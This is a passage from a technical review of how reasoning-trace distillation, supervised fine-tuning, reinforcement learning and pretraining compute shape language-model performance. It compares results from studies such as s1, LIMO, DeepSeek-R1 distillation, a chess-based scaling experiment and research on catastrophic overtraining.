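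The Chinese company DeepSeek worked on a much larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how an intermediate version of DeepSeek's R1 model generated several candidate solutions per question, and the developers kept the best ones. With some non-reasoning data added, this produced about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on these examples, without using reinforcement learning.

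### More computation for each question

A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations for each token it generates, and each token passes through the same fixed number of layers. A model that answers immediately must do the whole calculation in one pass through those layers. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can build on them, and the total computation grows to about 2NT for T tokens. By this estimate, a 3-billion-parameter model that writes 8,000 tokens uses 4.8 × 10¹³ operations, more than twice as many as a 14-billion-parameter model that writes 800 tokens.

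Pretraining compute doesn't include the computation a model uses to answer questions, so two models with equal pretraining compute may use very different amounts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that on 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

Extra computation helps less when a model uses it for separate attempts than when it extends a single line of reasoning. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Muennighoff and colleagues had software add the word "Wait" whenever their fine-tuned model would have stopped reasoning, so that it continued. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is only two more correct answers on the 30-problem test. The benefit levelled off after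 about six repetitions.

### What a thousand examples can do

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics examples. From a pool of tens of millions of problems, they selected ones that strong models often failed, and they chose well-organised solutions with frequent checks. AIME accuracy rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training the same model instead on 100,000 NuminaMath examples, which have shorter reasoning, lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 6.5%.

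Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retested both fine-tuned models in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They averaged scores over eight sampled answers per problem, while the original *s1* score used one answer per problem.

| Model | First report, before and after | Gain | Retest, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without added thinking | 26.7% → 50.0% | 23.3 | 14.6% → 35.8% | 21.2 |
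| LIMO | 16.5% → 57.1% | 40.6 | 14.6% → 53.8% | 39.2 |

In the retest, s1's final score was 14 points lower, but its gain was only two points smaller because the starting score was also lower. The large gains are therefore more reliable than the published scores.

The two studies give mixed evidence that careful selection matters more than quantity. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 randomly chosen traces gave an AIME score of 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the selected set and 53.3% for all 59,000. The test has 30 problems, so the last two scores differ by one answer. When Sun and colleagues used traces from R1, 1,000 examples chosen for their similarity to the test problems did about as well overall as a random sample, and larger datasets did better than either.

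### Students of different sizes

DeepSeek trained its six student models on the same examples, so the differences between their scores show how much the base model still matters. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
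| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but about half as high in programming. On the science questions, it scored only nine points above guessing. The leaderboard data showed a similar contrast between mathematics and knowledge, with the boundary rising on MATH Level 5. Within each family, larger students also scored higher on nearly every test. Pretraining compute therefore remained a useful predictor of students' scores, even though fine-tuning had raised every student's scores far above what its size would have suggested a year earlier.

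With less data, small students did much worse. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports results for ten models fine-tuned on two sets of solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One set contained long traces with reflection and checking, and the other contained short worked answers. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

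| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

Llama models went from losing to gaining in the same range, between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than the general model of that size. Li and colleagues suggest that small models struggle partly because they know too little about the subject. This may help explain the success of DeepSeek's smallest student, which started from a mathematics-specialised model.

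Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, found that more data can repair most of the damage. They fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models on between 8,000 and 220,000 correct R1 traces. At 8,000 traces, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 50% to 45% on an average of three mathematics benchmarks. It passed its old score with 16,000 traces, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did so with 32,000. Two models had not recovered after 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B had dropped from 14% to 11%, and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

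The models learned the style of long reasoning before they could use it well. In the Qwen models, the share of responses that reconsidered an earlier step rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on 8,000 traces. Longer answers have more steps where a mistake can occur. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error, it completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time but 60 steps only 55% of the time. On simple arithmetic problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 30% after the first 8,000 traces, while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600.

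Sun and colleagues found the same dip with far fewer traces. Their 32-billion-parameter model fell from 14.6% to 8.3% on AIME after 100 traces, then reached 31.3% after 200. The studies used different tests and training settings, so these thresholds aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 32-billion-parameter model needed hundreds of traces to benefit, while the 1.5-billion one needed tens of thousands. On this evidence, a weaker base model mostly just needs more traces to learn to reason, and only the very smallest models failed to improve with any number tested.

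Stopping fine-tuning early can also make accuracy seem to have reached a ceiling when it would have kept rising. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on increasing amounts of short and long solutions. Accuracy levelled off early with short solutions, but with long ones it passed 70% on MATH-500 and was still rising at 3.5 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama models of this size.

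### Traces against instruction data at equal compute

Reasoning traces contain many more tokens than ordinary answers, so a developer could instead spend the same fine-tuning compute on a larger model with shorter examples. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, compared these options. They used Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher, generating one answer to each of 1.3 million general prompts with its reasoning mode on and another with it off. For students, they took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained one copy of each on the plain answers and another on the reasoning traces.

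The study keeps the teacher and the prompts constant, but reasoning probably also made the teacher's final answers more accurate, so some of the benefit may come from better answers. The table gives average scores on two of the study's groups of benchmarks.

| Student | Open-ended mathematics: instruction | Open-ended mathematics: reasoning | General multiple choice: instruction | General multiple choice: reasoning |
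|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

In open-ended mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning student outscored the 14-billion instruction-tuned one. The advantage of traces did not shrink as models grew, and was 15 to 21 points at every size above 0.5 billion. On general multiple-choice questions, traces lowered the smallest student's score by six points and made no difference at 1.5 billion parameters. But on general open-ended questions, such as finding an answer in a passage, the smallest student scored 41.3 with traces and 24.9 without.

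Comparing students at equal fine-tuning compute instead of equal size changes the result. On general multiple choice, a 7-billion-parameter instruction student scored slightly higher than a 3-billion reasoning student while using a fifth of the fine-tuning compute. The 3-billion reasoning student beat a 14-billion instruction student in mathematics, but it needed about two and a half times as much fine-tuning compute, since a 14-billion instruction student takes roughly twice as much compute to train as a 7-billion one.

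Reasoning students also take more computation to run, since their answers are 7 to 15 times longer than those of instruction students of the same size. With the same computation per question, instruction tuning was usually the better choice. Traces became competitive on open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above. Small students wasted much of the extra computation on wrong answers, which were up to twice as long as right ones.

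The study is less clear about training compute at larger sizes. It reports in one place that no reasoning student matched an instruction student of equal training compute, and in another that reasoning students did better on open-ended tasks from 7 billion parameters up. The data can't settle this directly, because training a 7-billion-parameter student on traces takes far more compute than training any instruction student in the experiment. The comparison therefore depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the 14-billion-parameter model.

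Boizard and colleagues count only the compute used for fine-tuning and answering. That suits a developer who can download a base model, but it leaves out pretraining compute, which matters most here. If the base models saw equally many tokens, the 14-billion model took 4.7 times as much pretraining compute as the 3-billion one. Fine-tuning adds little to either total, since even at 10,000 tokens each, 1.3 million traces amount to 13 billion tokens, while pretraining uses trillions. With pretraining included, the 3-billion reasoning student reaches that mathematics score with much less compute than the 14-billion model. In this setting, training on traces instead of plain answers helped at least as much as a 4.7-fold increase in pretraining compute.

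When Boizard and colleagues trained student models on plain answers first and reasoning traces second, a 25% share of traces brought most of the improvement.

### Problems that more traces did not solve

Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 AIME problems into four tiers and measured how much data a student needed to solve each. All rows except the last are versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Reasoning traces | Easy (4) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
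|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 100.0% | 97.5% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| R1, the teacher | 100.0% | 98.8% | 78.1% | 9.4% |

A problem counted as medium if models fine-tuned on about 1,000 traces solved it more than half the time, and as extremely hard if nearly every model failed. These definitions partly produce the jump on medium problems and the zeros in the last column, so the steady rise on hard problems is more informative.

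Hard problems require a series of correct steps. Sun and colleagues split one geometry problem into four parts and gave each part to the LIMO model separately. LIMO solved the parts 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of 19% on the whole problem, and LIMO solved it in one of eight attempts. More traces make each step more reliable. Given 32 attempts per problem, models fine-tuned on 1,000 traces solved between 80% and 90% of the AIME problems at least once, while R1 solved 90% within eight attempts. Much of the remaining gap between the fine-tuned models and R1, their teacher, was therefore in how reliably they solved problems.

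Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy on hard problems levels off at about 65%. The model trained on the most data reached that figure, and they tested no larger dataset, so accuracy may have kept rising with more data. It was also nearly flat between 5,000 and 114,000 traces before it rose again at one million.

STILL-3, which also descends from the same Qwen model but can run Python code as it works, scored 25% on the extremely hard tier, so that tier is not a fixed limit of the base model either. The students' teacher, R1, tended to apply a few standard methods, such as setting up coordinates for any geometry problem. The students copied these habits, which may partly explain why they failed. A better teacher might have helped them solve more of these problems.

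### Drawing out an ability or teaching a procedure

Muennighoff and colleagues think that the ability to reason is already present after pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues add the condition that pretraining must have supplied the relevant knowledge. If so, the same traces should do little for a weaker base model. Ye and colleagues tested this by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture, on the LIMO examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% on MATH-500, compared with 94.8%.

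The difference is large for models with equal parameter counts. But the newer model was pretrained on more text as well as better mathematical data, so the test can't be used to separate the effect of compute from that of data quality. Ye and colleagues also don't give the older model's scores before fine-tuning, so it may have gained several points or none.

Boizard and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they trained all five of their student models on 300,000 mathematics traces. The table shows how many points each student gained or lost compared with a copy trained on plain answers to the same problems.

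| Student | Open-ended mathematics | General multiple choice | General open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −5.3 | −14.9 | −23.6 |
| 1.5B | +3.2 | −8.1 | −12.5 |
| 3B | +12.0 | −0.5 | −11.2 |
| 7B | +14.0 | +6.6 | −6.1 |
| 14B | +14.9 | +8.7 | −1.6 |

The benefit rises with model size in every column, as the elicitation account predicts. But small models might also fail because they lack the capacity to learn a new and complicated procedure, so other evidence is needed to decide between the two accounts.

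The content of the traces matters surprisingly little. Sun and colleagues trained separate models, each on 1,000 traces from a single field such as algebra, calculus or geometry, and all of them scored between 51% and 59% on AIME. A model can hardly learn the theorems needed for geometry from algebra solutions, so it must have learned them before fine-tuning. LIMO was fine-tuned only on mathematics, yet its score on GPQA's science questions rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. The *s1* data also produced a large gain despite containing many wrong answers.

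The gain from fine-tuning depends heavily on which model wrote the traces. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version of s1 replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. In Sun and colleagues' tests, this raised the AIME score from 35.8% to 56.3%, with the same base model and the same number of examples. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than teach the student to think for longer, because otherwise the choice of teacher should have made less difference.

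Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) separated the two accounts more directly in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct solutions to 7,500 training problems, which raised its accuracy on new problems by only 0.8 points, from 62.6% to 63.4%. They also trained a copy of the model with reinforcement learning, without a stronger teacher, and fine-tuned the original model on the copy's solutions. This raised accuracy by 11.6 points, so the copy's solutions were evidently better to learn from than the original model's own correct ones.

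Kim and colleagues also used pass@k with a large k to check whether students could solve new problems. They trained one student on a teacher's solutions only to problems that the base model could already sometimes solve. Its average accuracy rose, but the number of problems it could solve did not. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800,000 examples, solved additional problems. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to new knowledge in DeepSeek's data, whereas *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* attributes it to new reasoning patterns. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because DeepSeek's dataset was also far larger.

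These results best fit the view that a student model learns from the teacher how to work through a problem, such as when to check a result or try another approach, and applies this to facts and elementary steps it learned in pretraining. That would explain why a thousand traces on almost any mathematical topic can help a strong base model, and why traces help less with science questions that a small model has never learned to answer.

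### Counting the teacher's compute

A student model's 6ND total leaves out its teacher's compute, as with distilled models on the leaderboard, so distillation may only appear to break the link between compute and ability.

The teacher in *Scale or Reason?* uses 22 billion parameters per token. If it was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, like Qwen3-8B, that took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Pretraining a 3-billion-parameter student on 18 trillion tokens took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, about a fifteenth as much. Counting all of the teacher's pretraining compute toward this one student brings the total to 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, enough to pretrain a 47-billion-parameter model on the student's data. By that count, a developer without an existing teacher would do better to train the larger model.

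But one teacher can supply traces to many students. Pretraining a 14-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Suppose an instruction-tuned model of this size would match the 3-billion reasoning student in mathematics without distillation. Distillation would then take less compute overall if the teacher's pretraining were spread across about four or more 3-billion students. This estimate omits the teacher's reinforcement learning, which would raise the number of students needed.

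Generating the traces takes additional compute. The teacher uses about 2 × 22 billion operations per token, while training the 3-billion-parameter student uses 6 × 3 billion, so generating a trace takes about 2.4 times as much compute as one pass of training on it. A small dataset can require much more compute to produce than its size suggests. The Gemini model generated about 59 traces for every one that Muennighoff and colleagues used, and Ye and colleagues ran other models on a pool of tens of millions of problems to find 817.

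The large gains from fine-tuning on reasoning traces count against the claim that a model's own pretraining compute fixes what fine-tuning can achieve, regardless of where the traces come from. They don't contradict the claim that ability requires compute somewhere, because training the teacher also took compute. Students in these experiments generally stayed below their teachers. In open-ended mathematics, for example, Boizard and colleagues' best student, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the mathematics traces, scored 81.3, while its teacher scored 92.1.

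DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and the model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The version trained on R1's reasoning traces reached 72.6%. A developer whose own model is already the strongest has no stronger model's traces to train on, so its gains have to come from further reinforcement learning or more pretraining.

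## Pretraining runs designed to test what fine-tuning inherits

Most of the studies so far used base models as their developers released them, so models with more compute often had better data and newer designs too. Giving every model the same fine-tuning does not remove these differences. To isolate compute, researchers must pretrain the models themselves, vary only the model's size or the number of tokens, and then fine-tune every model in the same way. They can also hold compute constant and change the data. If compute alone matters, scores after fine-tuning should rise with compute and stay the same when only the data changes.

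Fine-tuning checkpoints from a single pretraining run takes less compute. But developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle of the run has not had the full benefit. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) warn in *EvoLM* that this can make comparisons between checkpoints unfair.

### Chess as a controlled test

Controlling the whole process is expensive with language, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special cases such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens.

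The researchers trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, using 11 compute budgets from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The runs ranged from about 200 million to about 52 billion tokens. All the models had the same basic architecture and were trained on the same collection of games.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on 33,000 chess puzzles and tested them on 1,480 others in five bands of difficulty. Each puzzle has a single best move at each step, and a model solves it only if it finds every move. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers removed every game that passed through a position in either set from the pretraining data.

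The researchers compared two kinds of SFT on the same number of puzzles. One trained the model to give the solution directly, and the other trained it to write a reasoning trace first. The traces contained only chess moves. To make them, the researchers had a pretrained model with 200 million parameters propose several ways the game might continue. They wrote these out one after another, followed by the best one as the answer.

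Three passes through the puzzles came to about 300 million tokens, counting padding. That is 0.6% of the tokens in the longest pretraining run, and a larger share of the shorter ones. Language models are usually fine-tuned on a much smaller share, so fine-tuning had a better chance than usual to erase differences between the base models.

### Chess scores after supervised fine-tuning

Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining always kept higher scores after SFT, over the whole range of compute. At a fixed size, pretraining compute therefore predicted the score after fine-tuning.

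Compute was a less reliable predictor when model size varied. Each compute budget had a best model size, because a model that is too large for its budget trains on too few games and one that is too small can't make full use of them. Before fine-tuning, the size with the lowest loss on unseen games was also close to the best at solving puzzles. Pretraining loss reflects how well a developer has divided the compute between parameters and tokens, while the formula 6ND gives only the total.

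The gain from fine-tuning depended on the metric. SFT without traces raised pass@1 at every size. It also raised pass@16 in models with 20 and 50 million parameters, but this gain shrank at 200 and 680 million. At these larger sizes, SFT with traces gave the highest pass@16, especially on hard puzzles, but a lower pass@1 than SFT without traces.

Shen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower pass@1. First, the traces include the opponent's replies, and a model may prepare for a reasonable reply other than the one in the puzzle. Pass@1 rose when the researchers replaced the predicted replies with the correct ones. Second, the final answer is a small part of each training example with a trace, so the model gets less practice at producing it.

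A programming error also lowered the trace results. The fine-tuning examples could be three times as long as anything in pretraining, but the code didn't apply a planned adjustment to how the models represent position in a long sequence. Fixing the error raised scores, particularly in smaller models, so the reported results may overstate the advantage of larger models.

The researchers also tested how well pretraining loss predicts later scores, using 36 base models and the puzzles of intermediate difficulty. A curve based on loss explained 70% of the variance in pass@1 right after SFT with traces, and 98% after a large amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score changed much less, from −0.92 after SFT to about −0.99 after reinforcement learning.

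Part of the contrast comes from measurement. The score after reinforcement learning was a value on a line fitted through many tests of the same model, which averages out random error, while the score after SFT was not smoothed in this way. Pretraining loss also predicted whether a fine-tuned model would solve a problem within 16 attempts better than whether it would solve it in one. In a separate set of fits, loss explained 89% of the variance in pass@16 after SFT, compared with 77% in pass@1.

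### What reinforcement learning adds

Shen and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only complete solutions. They used four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and summarised the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

- R is pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and C_RL is the compute spent on it.
- L is the pretraining loss. f(L) is the predicted score when C_RL is 10²⁰ FLOPs, and it rises as L falls.
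- g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C_RL. It depends on the number of parameters N and the number of pretraining tokens T.

More pretraining therefore predicted both a higher level and faster improvement. In the fits, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to g, while ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4. The pattern did not hold on easy puzzles, where the strongest models were already close to the maximum score.

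The formula's typical error was about two points on runs that the researchers had left out of the fit. When they left out every 680-million-parameter model, the error for those models was nearly five points, so forecasts for larger models are uncertain.

The ten models with 20 million parameters trained long enough for their scores to show signs of levelling off. The researchers used these curves to estimate the score each model would reach with unlimited reinforcement learning. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The models had the same size and fine-tuning, so this range is good evidence that pretraining can limit how much later training achieves. But the estimates are extrapolations, and they apply to one method of reinforcement learning.

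The researchers compared each move's probability before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it also brought some correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it made wrong moves more likely too. This helps explain why pass@1 rose throughout while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. For those models, using the same compute for more pretraining often improved pass@16 more.

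Chess probably overstates how much language models gain from longer pretraining. In the scaling law fitted to chess, training on ten times as many tokens removes 79% of the loss that more data can remove, compared with 48% under the usual exponent for language. Chess puzzles also have exact answers and require no knowledge of the world.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a language model of about a billion parameters, pretrained mainly on mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and trained each on another 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. This avoids the usual flaw in comparing checkpoints, which is that their learning rates have not finished decaying. All 14 then went through the same SFT, on about 860,000 worked solutions, and the same reinforcement learning. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher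 scores after reinforcement learning, and the correlation grew stronger as reinforcement learning continued. Models with more pretraining also improved faster. Because all 14 models came from one run at one size, this confirms the effect of more tokens but not of more parameters.

### Improvements that only fine-tuning makes visible

Pretraining can also prepare a model for a task without changing its score on that task. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, found this with OLMo-1B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned each selected checkpoint on four separate tasks, with 6,000 examples per task, and also on general instruction data, then tested the results on 18 datasets.

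On some datasets, such as HellaSwag, the base model's few-shot score rose early in pretraining and then levelled off. Fine-tuning did not help on these, even at early checkpoints that scored badly. The base model never improved on others, such as MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning produced large gains on MNLI at every checkpoint, and later checkpoints reached higher scores than earlier ones even though they had scored the same before fine-tuning.

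This agrees with the 56-model experiment, in which fine-tuning revealed differences between models that had all scored at chance. It also shows that a base model's score can mislead a developer who plans to fine-tune it. OLMo-1B's MNLI score did not improve during most of its pretraining, but stopping early would have been a mistake.

How the gain changed over pretraining is less clear. Sun and Dredze write that earlier checkpoints gained more from fine-tuning, but also that the benefit kept growing until about step 424,000. The second statement fits the MNLI results better. Differences in fine-tuning data partly explain the contrast between datasets. The models were fine-tuned on MNLI itself, but only on general instruction data before being tested on HellaSwag. That can't be the full explanation, because BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also improved despite having no fine-tuning examples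 of its own in the single-task experiments.

### Diminishing returns at 1 and 4 billion parameters

Qi and colleagues trained more than 100 models and fully decayed the learning rate in each run, which avoided the problem with checkpoints. They pretrained the models on 10 to 320 billion tokens of educational web text. Before fine-tuning, most of the models discussed here trained on another 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of them mathematical. SFT then used 100,000 mathematics questions with worked answers.

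The 1-billion-parameter model soon gained little from more pretraining. The base model's average score on ordinary benchmarks rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, but gained less than another point by 160 billion. After SFT, its mathematics score, based on the most common of 16 answers, rose from about 8% to 15% between 20 and 80 billion tokens but reached only 17% at 320 billion. Some scores on tasks outside mathematics fell slightly between 160 and 320 billion tokens.

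The next table compares the two sizes. Each score is an average over two mathematics benchmarks, with one answer per question. The compute figures come from the 6ND formula and exclude the extra 50 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 12.8% | 17.5% |
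| 1 billion | 320 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 22.0% | 27.8% |

At equal pretraining compute, the smaller model scored higher. This comparison understates its advantage, because the extra 50 billion tokens took four times as much compute in the larger model. Counting those tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model used about 40% more compute in total. It also scored slightly lower than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens with a quarter of the compute.

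Doubling the larger model's pretraining data from 80 billion to 160 billion tokens nearly doubled its score. Qi and colleagues conclude that increasing model size helps only once pretraining has reached the point of diminishing returns, which they put at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Yet this model, with 4 billion parameters, had been trained on only 40 tokens per parameter when its score jumped. Each combination of model size and token count had only one pretraining run, so an unusually poor run at 80 billion tokens could also explain the jump.

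### When longer pretraining lowers the fine-tuned score

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases in which more pretraining made fine-tuned models worse, rather than just improving them less. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on a dataset of conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as a version with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

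The effect did not appear in every test. When the model was trained to handle images, its score on that task kept rising with more pretraining, while some of its language benchmark scores fell. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens. That could mean that larger models are more robust, or only that these had not trained for long enough. The reversal in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, while training of the larger models stopped at about 430. If the ratio is what matters, Qwen3-8B, with 4,500 tokens per parameter, is well past the point where the reversal began in OLMo-1B.

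Springer and colleagues explain the effect by models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. They pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than this damage grows, so more training still leads to better predictions after the noise is added. Later, the damage grows faster and more training makes those predictions worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise.

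The researchers also derived this result in a simplified network with two layers and no non-linear steps. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Write σ for the strength of the next pattern, d for the network's width and γ for the size of the noise. Learning the pattern lowers the error by σ², but noise in the two layers now disturbs the pattern too, which adds 2dγ²σ. The net change in error is

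2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ

Learning the pattern therefore helps if σ is greater than 2dγ² and hurts if it is smaller. If 2dγ² is 1, learning a pattern of strength 3 changes the error by 3 − 9 = −6, while learning one of strength 0.5 changes it by 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. The network learns weaker patterns later, so long enough pretraining makes the disturbed network worse.

A developer can limit the damage by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, but the model may then learn the new task less well. When the researchers picked the best rate for each of six fine-tuning datasets, predictions eventually became worse on general text for four datasets and on the fine-tuning task itself for only two.

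### Replies to the overtraining result

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) dispute the cause in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attributing the damage to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. They measured sharpness, or how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. In two models whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, sharpness stayed flat during that period, regardless of the number of training tokens, and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, fine-tuning also began to cause a greater loss of abilities at that point.

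If the number of tokens were the only cause, the damage should have grown throughout the period of constant learning rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for the small models in the earlier study, where longer runs produced more sensitive models even though every run lowered the learning rate to zero. The number of tokens and the learning rate may both contribute.

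The harm from long pretraining also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeats the OLMo-1B experiment but moves training gradually from the pretraining objective to the instruction data. This reduced the harm while keeping performance on the fine-tuning task strong. Mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into fine-tuning also helped. Catastrophic overtraining is thus partly a result of switching abruptly to new data, and developers can reduce it without shortening pretraining.

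### Models with equal compute

Another way to test the compute rule is to hold compute constant and see whether fine-tuned scores still differ. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens. The versions differed in their mix of data, how the researchers filtered and labelled it, and the training objective. Some learned to predict the next token, some to fill in missing passages, and some to do both.

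After fine-tuning all 50 models, the researchers checked how often a measurement taken before fine-tuning had identified the better model in a pair. Pretraining compute could not separate the models because it was the same for all of them. The usual substitute is perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with the loss. The table shows the share of the 1,225 pairs that each measurement ranked correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

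| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score on questions with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing: the model with the better perplexity was usually the worse one after fine-tuning. This is probably because the models had different pretraining objectives. A model trained only on next-token prediction has an advantage on a test of next-token prediction, whether or not it has learned more that is useful for other tasks. This also explains why loss predicted scores so well in chess, where every model had the same objective and the same kind of data. A classifier that combined five measurements picked the better model in about 75% of pairs.

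In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) kept the objective the same and changed only the data. They pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, at 240 million parameters (12 billion tokens) and 1 billion parameters (52 billion tokens). They then fine-tuned all the models on the same instruction data. For each of 20 benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before SFT and the nine after.

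The correlation averaged 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones, but it varied widely between benchmarks. Tests of science and commonsense knowledge mostly had high correlations. Two tests of word meaning and reading, WiC and MultiRC, had correlations below 0.3 at both sizes, and MNLI had a correlation of −0.34 at 240 million parameters. With only nine mixtures, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the averages are more reliable than the results for individual tests.

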